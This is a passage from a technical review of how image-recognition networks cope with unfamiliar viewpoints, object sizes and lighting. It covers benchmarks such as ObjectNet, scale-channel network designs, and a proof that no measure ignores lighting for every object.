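Those other pictures mostly come from people, who tend to photograph an object from similar directions. They photograph a chair from the front or slightly to one side, for example, and rarely from underneath. *Every9D-22M* (Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, 2026) plots the directions from which cameras viewed the objects in several image collections. In ImageNet3D, which has about 86,000 photographs in 200 categories, and in the older PASCAL3D+, the views cluster closely around those where the camera is roughly level with the object, and views from far above or below are rare. The paper's own collection covers the possible directions much more evenly. It uses frames from 114,000 videos in which people filmed everyday objects, often from nearly all the way round.

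Sommer and colleagues then trained a model on these frames to estimate the orientation of objects. It was more accurate than earlier large models on every benchmark except ImageNet3D, where it overtook them only after also training on ImageNet3D's photographs. Estimating an object's orientation is a different task from naming it, but the result shows how a test with a narrow range of views can favour a model trained on the same narrow range.

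Many large collections draw on websites such as Flickr, where people post the pictures they are pleased with, and this narrows the range of views further. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue in *ObjectNet* that it selects against odd rotations, untidy backgrounds, partly hidden objects and poor light. A network can therefore score well on new photographs from the same websites and still recognise objects poorly from other views.

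### Random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, were among the first to use rendered objects to measure how unfamiliar viewpoints affect recognition. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic. Of these, 20 were vehicles and the rest were things found near roads, such as traffic lights. They rendered each object against plain grey and tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on the images. On 36 ordinary views of each object, the network was right 83% of the time, slightly more often than on ImageNet's own photographs. When the researchers chose the rotation and position at random, the median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%.

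The wrong answers varied widely. Across all objects and poses, the network produced 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. It was usually less confident when it was wrong, but a typical object still received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7. The network was far better at recognising ball-like objects, which Alcorn and colleagues tested separately. This is expected, because a ball's outline stays the same as it turns.

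The 3% figure reflects changes in both viewpoint and position, although it is often quoted as a result about viewpoint alone. The random poses also moved the object sideways, vertically, and towards or away from the camera, and the correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. In a second experiment, the researchers separated these factors by taking 100 poses of each object that the network had recognised and changing one quantity at a time to random new values. The table gives the typical share of these changes that caused an error, and the smallest change that caused one.

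| What changed | Changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

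Changing an object's yaw impaired recognition less than changing its pitch or roll. This is consistent with how people take photographs, since they often photograph a bus from different sides but seldom photograph one tipped over. Distance affected recognition as much as roll did, so the models probably failed on the random poses partly because many of the objects appeared small.

The small angles in the last column were measured from starting poses chosen at random from the few that the network had recognised, and many of these must have been close to poses it would get wrong. An upright bus photographed from a usual angle can turn further than the 8° listed before the network fails, as the 83% accuracy on ordinary views shows.

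Alcorn and colleagues also tested other networks on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong. AlexNet failed on 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4%. These rates are not strong evidence that the networks share the same weaknesses, because in another experiment in the paper AlexNet failed almost as often (99.67%) on random poses of the same objects. The result for YOLOv3 is more informative. This network locates objects as well as naming them and had trained on a different collection of photographs. It failed on 75.5% of the poses, for the 13 objects it had been trained to find.

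Retraining AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on those objects to 6.7%, but it still failed 89.2% of the time on seven other objects from the same categories. The network had learned how those particular 3D models look from all sides, but much less about how fire engines in general look from below.

### ObjectNet

A network tested on rendered images may fail because they look artificial. Barbu and colleagues avoided this problem by hiring 5,982 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph real objects at home with their phones. An app chose the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), the camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45°) and one of 50 rotations of the object. It then drew a box on the phone's screen with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker lined the object up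 with the box. Workers aligned the objects to within about 20°. After checks, 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs remained, in 313 categories, of which 113 also exist in ImageNet. The dataset is for testing only, and its licence forbids training on it.

On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's images than on ImageNet's. Later networks did better on both tests, but the gap stayed about the same. ResNet-152's top answer was correct for 29% of the ObjectNet images.

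The researchers made a one-time exception to their rule against training on the images and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them, to test whether the model only needed some exposure to them. Training on eight images per category raised its accuracy to 39%, and training on 64 raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight images per category had typically added about 37 percentage points. The earlier layers stayed fixed, and their features were evidently a poor basis for recognising these objects.

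Barbu and colleagues tried to measure how much the object's rotation, the camera angle and the room each contributed to the drop in accuracy. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 20 points for rotation, 15 for camera angle and 15 for room. They report that choosing only the favourable settings mostly restored ImageNet-level accuracy. These gaps are probably too large, because the researchers sorted the settings from best to worst within each category before averaging over categories. A category has about 160 images, so each of the three camera angles has a little over 50. With so few images, the best angle would beat the worst by something like 8 to 10 points even if the angle made no difference.

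### How much of the drop is clutter?

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, raised the different objection that ObjectNet mixes recognising an object with knowing which object to name. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one object close up, whereas an ObjectNet photograph may show a banana on a crowded kitchen counter. A network that answers "toaster" when there is a toaster next to the banana is marked wrong, although it may have recognised the toaster correctly.

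Borji drew a box round the target in all 18,574 images from the shared categories and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points over the original figures. It rose by 20 to 30 points when he ran both the full images and the boxes through his own code, which is a fairer comparison because nothing else changed. For bananas, one network went from 27% to 70%. Part of the gain comes from size, because the cropped object fills much more of the network's input.

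Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if the whole gain of up to 30 points carried over to the original results. Viewpoint doesn't account for all of that remainder. While drawing the boxes, he found objects half hidden by the hand holding them, unusual specimens, dim pictures, some wrong labels and a good many objects that he could hardly identify himself. He also lists groups of categories that are easy to confuse, such as bath towel, bed sheet and dishcloth. The objection is therefore largely right about the headline figure. ObjectNet shows that viewpoint matters in real photographs, but its original gap of 40 to 45 points doesn't measure how much. A cleaner measurement would keep the object and background the same and change only the pose.

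### Thirty-eight networks and seventeen objects

Abbas and Deny measured this with rendered images. They rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time and placed each on two natural backgrounds and a grey one. This produced 27,540 images with the object at least 11° from upright, and another 1,683 with smaller angles, which served as the familiar condition. ResNet-50 reliably recognised all 17 objects when they were upright.

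Abbas and Deny found that all 38 networks became less accurate, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points and averaging 29.5. Architecture and training objective made little difference, but the amount of training data made a large one. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images and has 480 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A version with 66 million parameters and the same training data did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images, so a network apparently has to be large to benefit from that much data. SWAG did worse than Noisy Student despite being trained on 3.6 billion images, and CLIP, trained on 400 million, did worse than its amount of data would suggest. Abbas and Deny note that CLIP, unlike the other two, had no final round of training on the ImageNet categories.

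Networks failed most often when the object was rotated 90° in depth. An object at 180° is further from upright, but its outline is easier because, from a distance, an object has the same outline from opposite directions, apart from a reflection, and its long axis appears at full length again. At 90°, the camera may point straight along that axis. This explanation would account for some of the errors, though the paper does not test it. Noisy Student mistook a tank at 90° for a shield and a cannon for a harp, errors that a person would be unlikely to make.

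Surprisingly, rotating an object within the image plane harmed recognition in most networks almost as much as rotating it in depth. In-plane rotation is simpler in principle, but that does not help a network trained on few examples of it.

Noisy Student was trained on rotated photographs. It recognised objects very well when the entire picture was rotated, background included, less well when only the object was rotated within the picture, and worst when the object was rotated in depth. Rotating flat photographs evidently doesn't teach a network what the underside of a tank looks like, which is what one would expect from the formulas at the start of this section. The evidence is indirect, since Abbas and Deny had no otherwise identical network trained without rotated photographs.

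They also combined changes, this time with a grey background throughout. Turning an object about all three axes at once cost another 6 to 16.5 points compared with turning it about one. When they changed its size as well, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points relative to the usual poses, and even Noisy Student was right only about 75% of the time. A simple rule predicted the result well for most networks:

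$P(\text{rotated and rescaled}) = P(\text{rotated}) \times P(\text{rescaled})$

where each $P$ is the probability of a correct answer. A network that names 80% of rotated objects and 90% of rescaled ones should then name 72% of objects that are both. If the rule held for more kinds of change, five changes that each left 90% of the answers correct would together leave only 59%. A network can thus pass every test of a single factor and still do badly when a real scene changes several of them.

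The average drop was smaller, at 5.2 points, on photographs that people took while walking round real objects, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on these as on ordinary photographs. Walking round a chair shows its back and sides but not its underside, so the smaller drop is more relevant to applications in which objects stay upright. The larger drop could also change noticeably with a different selection of objects, since the rendered set contains only 17.

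### Recent encoders on ObjectNet

Most recent systems start from a large pretrained image encoder, which produces one list of numbers for the whole image and one for each patch. Some encoders, such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's PEcore, learned by matching images to their captions. Others, such as Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, learned from images alone.

These encoders have closed most of the ObjectNet gap. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), PEcore picks the category whose description best matches the image, without training on labelled examples of the categories. It is right on 88.2% of images in the 113 shared categories and 79.0% across all 313. SigLIP 2 scores 88.0% and 78.1%. Accuracy on the shared categories rose from 71.9% for the smallest PEcore to 88.2% for the largest, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 78.4% to 85.4%. The larger versions also took higher-resolution images, which probably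 helped with small objects.

*DINOv3* (2025) compares encoders in a way closer to the original ObjectNet experiment. For each encoder, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on ImageNet, left the encoder unchanged, and tested the result on both datasets. The last column of the table is from a different test of whether the encoder gives similar numbers to the same part of an object in two photographs.

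| Encoder | Naming objects: ImageNet | Naming objects: ObjectNet | Matching parts across views |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 80.2% | 39.9% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 49.4% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 69.7% | 55.0% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 68.4% | 59.4% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 60.1% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 54.5% | 54.6% |

For the three best encoders, the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy is now about 9 to 10 points. This isn't exactly comparable with the original gap of 40 to 45 points, because the ImageNet column covers all 1,000 categories, but that alone couldn't explain such a large improvement. The table also shows that ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of ObjectNet accuracy. Franca is less than 4 points behind DINOv3 on ImageNet but almost 25 behind on ObjectNet.

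It is harder to tell how much of this progress comes from better handling of viewpoint. If clutter caused much of the old drop, as Borji argues, better handling of clutter may have caused much of the recovery. An average over 50 rotations can also hide a few in which a model nearly always fails, which is one reason some researchers search automatically for the worst viewpoint.

### Matching parts is a different ability from naming

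The encoders rank quite differently in the last column of the table. PEcore is the best at naming objects but the worst at matching their parts, while DINOv2 is second best at matching parts and second worst at naming objects on ObjectNet.

The matching test uses pairs of photographs of one object from different directions. For a patch in the first photograph, such as one on the handle of a jug, the program finds the patch in the second photograph whose numbers are most similar. The match counts as correct if it is close enough to the true position, which is known from the object's 3D shape. Naming an object doesn't require distinguishing its parts in this way. An encoder could give every patch of the jug the same numbers, all meaning "jug", and the classifier would be right every time while the matching would be little better than guesswork. The test also used only each encoder's last layer.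 As the full title of *Perception Encoder* says, a network's best features may lie in earlier layers, so PEcore may contain more information about parts than its 39.9% suggests.

*DINOcular* (2026) reports the matching results by the angle between the two photographs. It tests smaller versions of the DINO encoders and a new encoder, also called DINOcular, which uses estimated depth along with the picture.

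| Encoder | 0–30° apart | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92.3% | 67.9% | 45.4% | 32.0% |
| DINOv3 | 96.3% | 71.8% | 41.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOcular (small) | 89.1% | 57.3% | 33.9% | 25.3% |

All three match parts almost perfectly between neighbouring views but fail to match most parts between views at right angles. DINOv3 beats its predecessor up to 60° but does worse at larger angles, so a model with a better average can still be worse at wide angles. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that errors grew steadily with the angle for encoders that process one picture at a time.

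Models lose much less of their ability to tell what kind of object a patch belongs to. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) stored patches from photographs of 15 kinds of object, each with its correct label. They labelled every patch of a new photograph using the 30 stored patches most like it, then measured how well the labelled area overlapped with the object's true area, where 1 is a perfect score. In the easiest setting, they stored views 30° apart and tested the angles in between. In the hardest, they stored a single view and tested angles up to 90° away.

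DINOv3 scored 0.809 in the easiest setting and 0.773 in the hardest, a loss of 4%. In the matching test, accuracy for the same size of DINOv3 fell from 96.3% to 25.4%. The two tests use different photographs, but the contrast makes sense because a patch from the back of a sofa still resembles other sofa patches more than it resembles patches of a toilet or a toy cow, even if nothing in the stored view corresponds to it exactly.

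SigLIP 2 scored only 0.564 in the easiest setting and 0.481 in the hardest, so most of its shortfall in the hardest setting is not due to large changes of angle. The encoder TIPS is a better example of a failure across views, since its score fell from 0.667 to 0.462. For all seven encoders, scores fell most with the first small turns away from the stored view and progressively less with further turns.

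When an object is familiar, an encoder can rely on what it has learned about the object's category. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) avoided this by using Shepard–Metzler figures, abstract shapes made of cubes that psychologists use to test whether people can recognise a shape after it has been rotated. The study compared several sizes of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and an encoder trained on labelled photographs. When the figures could be rotated freely in three dimensions, only two deep layers of the largest DINOv3 contained the information needed to tell them apart.

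Training can improve matching, though it sometimes makes labelling slightly worse. The small DINOcular model was also trained on pairs of photographs of one object to give the same part similar numbers in both. It matched 25.3% of parts between views 90° to 120° apart, compared with 16.5% for a version that lacked this step and saw fewer images. On a standard test of labelling every pixel in a scene, it scored 33.9, compared with 36.0 for the other version.

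## Objects that appear larger or smaller than in training

"Scale" can mean an object's physical size, the share of the picture it fills or the number of pixels it covers, and these can change separately. For example, a toy car 10 cm long, photographed from 1 m away, covers as many pixels as a real 4 m car at 40 m.

For an object that faces the camera, the height in the picture is

$h = fH/Z$

where $H$ is the object's real height, $Z$ its distance and $f$ the focal length of the camera, expressed in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 34 pixels tall at 50 m and 17 at 100 m. A step of 5 m matters far more at close range. Between 5 m and 10 m the height falls from 340 pixels to 170, but between 50 m and 55 m it only falls from 34 to 31.

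Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that most cameras have a focal length in pixels close to the width of the picture. In a picture 1,000 pixels square, the pedestrian at 50 m would therefore be about 34 pixels tall, or 3.4% of the height. Many networks take inputs of only 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking the whole picture to that size leaves the pedestrian less than 8 pixels tall, still 3.4% of the height. Cutting out a 224-pixel square instead keeps all 34 pixels, which preserves the available detail, and raises the pedestrian's share of the height to 15%, which reduces the proportion of background.

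### Why convolution handles shifts but not sizes

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so its responses to a chair move with the chair. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* shows that a linear operation that treats all positions alike must be a convolution. In practice, the responses follow the object only approximately, because many layers skip every other position to save computation and objects near the border may be cut off.

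Convolutional networks have no such built-in way to handle a change of size. If a slat in the chair's backrest is one pixel wide, a filter three pixels wide covers both its edges. If the chair appears eight times as large, the same filter covers only one edge at a time. Deeper layers respond to larger patterns, but they use other filters, which the network has to learn separately. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, note that the filter size, the number of layers and the pooling together give a network a preferred object size. Vision transformers have a similar limitation because their patches have a fixed width in pixels.

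Pooling replaces the responses at neighbouring positions with their maximum or average. This makes the output less sensitive to small shifts and lets later layers draw on a larger area, but it doesn't make the network respond the same way to a small chair and a large one. An image pyramid is a set of copies of the picture at different resolutions. This makes it more likely that the object appears at a familiar size in one of them, but whether the final answer stays the same depends on how the network combines the copies. Random-crop training enlarges random parts of the training pictures, so the network learns from objects at many sizes. That helps within the range of sizes it produces. When Jansson and Lindeberg trained a plain convolutional network on digits of sizes 1 to 2, it did no better outside that range than networks trained on a single size.

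### A mismatch between training and testing

Random cropping also had a side effect, which Touvron and colleagues measured in 2019. The standard procedure picked a region covering between 8% and 100% of a training picture and resized it to, say, 224 by 224 pixels. A region half as wide as the picture thus made everything in it twice as large as the whole picture would have done. For testing, the usual procedure resized the whole picture to slightly more than 224 pixels and cut out the middle. The two sizes of the same object were related by

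$r_{test} / r_{train} = 1.15\,\sigma$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the training region as a share of the picture's width, between 0.28 and 1. On average the ratio was about 0.80, so objects looked a fifth smaller in testing than in training. In the extreme case they looked a third as large.

The remedy was to use larger test pictures. ResNet-50, trained at 224 pixels, correctly classified 77.0% of ImageNet's test photographs at 224 pixels and 78.4% at 288. Cancelling a ratio of 0.80 requires a test picture 1.25 times as large, or 280 pixels, which is close to the best-performing size. Accuracy fell to 76.6% at 448 pixels, so the gain can't simply have come from extra detail.

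Larger pictures also cause a problem in the last layers. ResNet-50 averages its final responses over a grid of 7 by 7 positions at 224 pixels but 14 by 14 at 448, so the averages have a different spread from those the classifier was trained on. Touvron and colleagues therefore briefly retrained the classifier and the normalisation step that precedes the averaging. Accuracy rose to 79.0% with test pictures of 384 pixels. This is well above the 280 needed to match object sizes, so extra detail probably contributed too. A network trained at 128 pixels and adjusted for 224 scored 77.1%, about the same as one trained at 224, and took less time to train. A follow-up with the same main title, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020), applied the method to the newer EfficientNet networks.

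The total drop was only two points because random cropping had already exposed the network to a wide range of sizes. Drops are much larger when training covers only one size.

### Networks with scale channels

Some researchers build the treatment of size into the network. Jansson and Lindeberg do this with *scale channels*, which work as follows:

1. The program makes many copies of the picture, some enlarged and some shrunk.
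2. It cuts a window of the same size in pixels from the middle of each copy. In an enlarged copy the window contains a small central area in close-up, and in a shrunken copy it contains much more of the scene.
3. The same network, with the same weights, processes every window and gives each category a score.
4. For each category, the program takes the maximum or the average of the scores across all copies.

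Suppose copies of an image are rescaled by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, and their scores for "chair" are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. If the chair now appears twice as large, the copy rescaled by ½ looks as the unscaled copy did before. The scores shift one place left, becoming 0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and a new value. The maximum is still 0.9 unless the new value is higher.

In symbols, let $\phi$ be the shared network and $S_s f$ the picture $f$ rescaled by $s$. When the object grows by a factor $t$, channel $s$ computes

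$\phi(S_s S_t f) = \phi(S_{st} f)$

which is what channel $st$ computed before. The set of channels is therefore equivariant to size (Lindeberg's term is *covariant*), and pooling over the channels makes the final answer invariant. The proof requires an unlimited range of channels. With a finite range, the network must also learn to give low scores to objects that look far too large or too small, which is why Jansson and Lindeberg train it from scratch with channels beyond the sizes it needs.

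The design was tested on handwritten digits, resized to between half and eight times their original size and placed in 112×112-pixel images. The table gives the average accuracy over each range of test sizes. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Sizes in training | Tested at ½–1 | Tested at 1–4 | Tested at 4–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 1 | 88% | 51% | 12% |
| Plain convolutional network | 4 | 11% | 54% | 83% |
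| Plain convolutional network | 1 to 4 | 88% | 99% | 74% |
| Scale channels, combined by a learned layer | 1 | 81% | 49% | 5% |
| Scale channels, averaged | 1 | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| Scale channels, averaged | 4 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

With averaging, training on one size was nearly as good as training on all of them. The version with a learned layer shows that shared weights alone are not enough, because training on digits of size 1 barely constrains the weights that layer gives to the channels that matter for size 4. Jansson and Lindeberg also tried sliding the network across each whole copy instead of using only the middle. This version, trained on size 1, averaged 98% at sizes 1 to 4 but 70% at sizes 4 to 8, probably because an enlarged copy contains fragments of digits that can produce strong but wrong scores.

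### Lost detail or failure to generalise?

A network may miss a 17-pixel pedestrian because the picture has too little detail left to tell a person from a post, in which case no other network could do better. It may also have failed to learn to use the detail that remains. Researchers can distinguish these causes by training a second network of the same design on objects of that size and testing both on the same pictures. If the second network succeeds, the first failed to generalise. If both fail, lost detail is the likelier cause, although the design or training may also be at fault.

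When tested on digits of sizes 1 to 4, the plain network was right 51% of the time after training only on size 1 and 99% after training on the full range. The pictures therefore contained enough information, and nearly all the errors after training on size 1 came from a failure to generalise. The same is true of the smallest digits. A plain network trained on size 4 did barely better than chance on them, while one trained on size 1 got 88% right. The cause of errors on the largest digits is less clear, because some of those digits no longer fit in the picture.

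Photographs with few pixels are harder to interpret. Jansson and Lindeberg also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories, and resized the test pictures. At half size, the plain network scored about 40% and the scale-channel networks scored over 70%, so roughly 30 points of the plain network's errors were avoidable. Nobody trained a network on the half-size pictures, so it is unclear how many of its other errors were due to lost detail. At double size, where enlarging the tightly framed pictures cuts off parts of the objects, the plain network scored about 30% and the scale-channel networks about 50%.

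### Newer designs and their limits

A network can resize its filters instead of the picture, which is mathematically equivalent. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) build each filter from a few standard components that blur the picture and then measure how its brightness changes, and the network learns how to weight them. Six channels share these weights but blur by different widths, and the network pools their scores as before. The 2026 version has 18 layers and adds connections that carry a layer's input past it, which makes deep networks easier to train.

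Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained the network at one size and tested it from half to double that size. On pictures of clothing, its accuracy was 94.3% at the training size and almost the same at larger sizes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 92% at the training size, some 7 points higher than that of their 2025 design without the extra connections, and it also varied less with size. Versions with only one channel lost accuracy sharply at every unfamiliar size, so most of the benefit came from using several channels.

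The hardest test used STL-10, which has larger photographs of animals and vehicles. Accuracy at the training size was 88% to 90%, depending on the pooling method. It did not fall at double size when the program took the maximum over channels or a smoothed version of it, but at half size it fell by 9 to 11.5 points. Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute the drop mainly to lost resolution, and perhaps also to the mirrored borders they used to fill the space around shrunken pictures. Training a single channel first and then all six greatly improved accuracy on the same small pictures, so at least part of the original drop came from training.

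Building in equivariance doesn't guarantee such results. On CIFAR-10, DISCO, a rival equivariant network with about five times as many parameters, was nearly 4 points more accurate than Perzanowski and Lindeberg's network at the training size, but less accurate once the size differed by a factor of about 1.4. Perzanowski and Lindeberg ran this comparison themselves, and they report that changes to the smaller version of DISCO could improve its accuracy on small pictures but reduce it on large ones.

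Extra channels also slow training and use more memory. These experiments used small pictures and at most 16 categories, and they mostly covered a fourfold range of sizes, whereas a pedestrian looks 20 times taller from 5 m away than from 100 m. Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that one kind of processing can cover size differences of a factor of 100 or more, because an object a few pixels tall has to be recognised from different evidence than one that fills the picture.

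Resizing a photograph also differs from moving the camera, which is what the renderer behind MAPS does. A camera that moves closer records new detail, such as the grain of a chair's wood, but enlarging a photograph only spreads the existing detail over more pixels. The resizing experiments are therefore better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar size itself than of how they handle a closer view.

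### People recognise new characters at new sizes

People can recognise a new shape at a new size after a single glance. Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, tested ten people who had no experience of Korean writing. A Korean letter appeared at the centre of the screen for 33 ms, and about two seconds later a second letter appeared, also for 33 ms. The second was either the same letter or a chosen distractor, and participants said which, so guessing would be right half the time.

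Average accuracy was above 85% when one letter was 0.5° wide and the other 2°, and above 83% when they were 0.5° and 5°, a tenfold difference. Neither result differed significantly from accuracy when both letters were small. With ten participants, a slight effect is still possible, but the results rule out a drop anywhere near as large as the plain network's on digits. Three native Korean readers scored above 92%, and the change of size affected them no differently than the others.

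People found changes of position harder than changes of size. After one glance at a half-degree letter in the centre of view, their accuracy dropped markedly when the second letter appeared only 1° to the side, although they could still recognise 2° letters as far out as 7°. Plain convolutional networks instead tolerate changes of position well but changes of size poorly.

Han and colleagues then gave the task to a plain convolutional network and a network with ten scale channels, both trained on handwritten digits at many sizes and positions. They counted a network's answer as "same" if its internal responses to two Korean letters were similar enough. The plain network recognised the digits at all the trained sizes. On the Korean letters, it beat chance when the size changed but did significantly worse than both the scale-channel network and the people. Its tolerance to size evidently carried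 over only partly to new characters.

Unlike the networks, the participants had spent their lives seeing other letters and objects at many distances. Han and colleagues accept that human tolerance to size could be inborn or develop early in life, and the wide size tolerance of some IT neurons is compatible with either. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* also found that people learned new objects from a few views faster than the models it tested. Those views varied in position, size, background and rotation at the same time, so the result can't show how much of the human advantage came from tolerance to size.

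## Objects under unfamiliar lighting

A change of lighting alters the pixel values in an image but leaves each part of an object in the same place, whereas turning the object or moving it away shifts its parts to other pixels. A stronger lamp raises all the values, and a coloured one raises some colour channels more than others. Moving the lamp changes which surfaces are bright, where the shadows fall and, on shiny materials, where the highlights (small reflections of the lamp) appear. Some tests separate these effects. For example, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for robot-control models, has separate settings for the light's colour, direction, highlights and shadows.

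Images taken in dim light are noisier because the number of photons reaching each pixel varies at random, and this variation is proportionally larger when there are fewer photons. The count typically varies by about 100, or 1%, for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average, and by about 10, or 10%, for one that collects 100. A higher ISO setting amplifies the noise along with the signal. A slower shutter collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture (the opening in the lens) also collects more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.

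### Two sides of a box

Under a single lamp, the pixel value of a matte surface is its reflectance $\rho$ multiplied by the light that reaches it, which depends on the surface's tilt $\theta$ away from the lamp, as it did for the chair's seat:

$I = \rho L\cos\theta$

Here $L$ is the strength of the light where it reaches the object, so it already allows for the lamp's distance.

A grey box can stand with one vertical edge towards the camera, so that one side faces 45° to the left and the other 45° to the right. Both sides reflect half the light that reaches them. A lamp 30° to the left of the camera is 15° from the direction the left side faces and 75° from the direction the right side does.

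| Lamp | Left side | Right side | Left side's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° to the left, strength 100 | 48 | 13 | 79% |
| 30° to the left, strength 200 | 97 | 26 | 79% |
| 30° to the right, strength 100 | 13 | 48 | 21% |

Normalisation, here dividing each value by the total, completely undoes the doubling but does not correct for the move, which makes the other side brighter.

For colour, the same formula applies separately to red, green and blue. One reddish lamp multiplies each channel by its own factor, so normalising each channel removes the tint. If a red lamp stands on the left and a blue one on the right, the two sides of the box take on different colours, and no single factor per channel corrects both.

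The first picture in the table is also ambiguous. A flat card facing a lamp of strength 100 would give the same values, 48 and 13, if its two halves were painted to have reflectances of 0.48 and 0.13.

### No measure ignores lighting for every object

*In search of illumination invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves that this ambiguity extends to any two pictures. For example, given a photograph of a chair and one of a cup, there is always a single matte object that looks exactly like the chair photograph under one lamp and exactly like the cup photograph under another.

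The proof constructs the object. Let $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{l}$ be arrows towards the two distant lamps, with lengths equal to their strengths, and let $\hat{\mathbf{n}}$ be the direction the surface faces at a given pixel. The matte formula then gives

$I = \rho\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{n}}, \quad J = \rho\,\mathbf{l}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{n}}$

Multiplying the first equation by $\mathbf{l}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{n}}$ and the second by $\mathbf{s}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{n}}$ makes their right-hand sides equal, and the reflectance drops out:

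$(I\,\mathbf{l} - J\,\mathbf{s})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{n}} = 0$

This fixes the slope of the surface in one direction at every pixel. In the simplest case, the lamp for the cup picture is at the camera, and the lamp for the chair picture is equally strong and directly to one side. The sideways slope then equals $I/J$. Where both pictures have the value 30, the slope is 1, a tilt of 45° towards the side lamp. Where the chair picture has 60 and the cup picture 30, the slope is 2. Adding up the slopes along each row gives the shape, and either of the first two equations then gives the reflectance. If a reflectance comes out above 1, assuming stronger lamps lowers it.

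Chen and colleagues show that a smooth surface of this kind exists for almost any pair of lamp directions, and that it can be chosen so that it casts no shadows on itself. Such shadows would make the equations invalid. They assume that the pictures are smooth and have no completely black pixels. An earlier proof by Moses and Ullman relied on objects made of flat patches that might not touch.

If a calculation on a single picture gave the same result for an object under any lighting, it would have to give the same result for the chair picture and the cup picture, because one object can produce both. The same is true of every pair of pictures, so the calculation would give the same result for all of them and could not tell any objects apart. This holds even when light bounces between parts of the object, as long as the calculation's result changes smoothly with the picture.

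### Why recognition is still possible

The proof allows any shape and any pattern of paint. An object that looks like a chair under one lamp and a cup under another would be a rippled relief with paint calculated for every pixel, which people are unlikely to encounter. A network only needs to be accurate for objects and lighting that actually occur.

Restricting the kinds of objects can make an exact lighting invariant possible again. According to *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011), a change of light in a flat matte scene only multiplies the pixel values by one number and adds another, and normalisation can reverse both.

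For ordinary solid objects, Chen and colleagues looked for a measure that usually changes little with the lighting. They chose the gradient direction, which is the direction in which brightness rises fastest at each pixel. At the edge of a painted stripe on a flat surface, it always points straight across the edge, wherever the lamp is. On a plain mug, it always runs around the mug, because the surface curves only that way. Moving the lamp to the other side may reverse the direction, but it stays on the same line.

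To check this, they photographed 20 objects, including a telephone, a keyboard and folded cloth, under 64 flashes mounted on a dome. At any pixel, the gradients under two flashes most often pointed the same way. They then used these statistics to recognise ten people from 440 photographs, with one front-lit picture of each person for comparison. When the lamp was 50° to 77° from the camera's line of sight, the method had an error rate of 1.4%. Comparing pixel values by correlation had an error rate of 65%, even though that method had more pictures of each person. A test on ten people can't establish a precise error rate, but the difference is very large.

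Modern networks do not have this rule built in. They can learn similar regularities from photographs, but these will reflect the objects and lights in their training set.

### Photographs of screens and prints

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested networks on real changes in lighting and camera settings. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures. Its test set covers 1,000 of the original photographs, each shot five times with automatic exposure and 27 times with manual settings under each lighting condition. The manual shots use every combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures.

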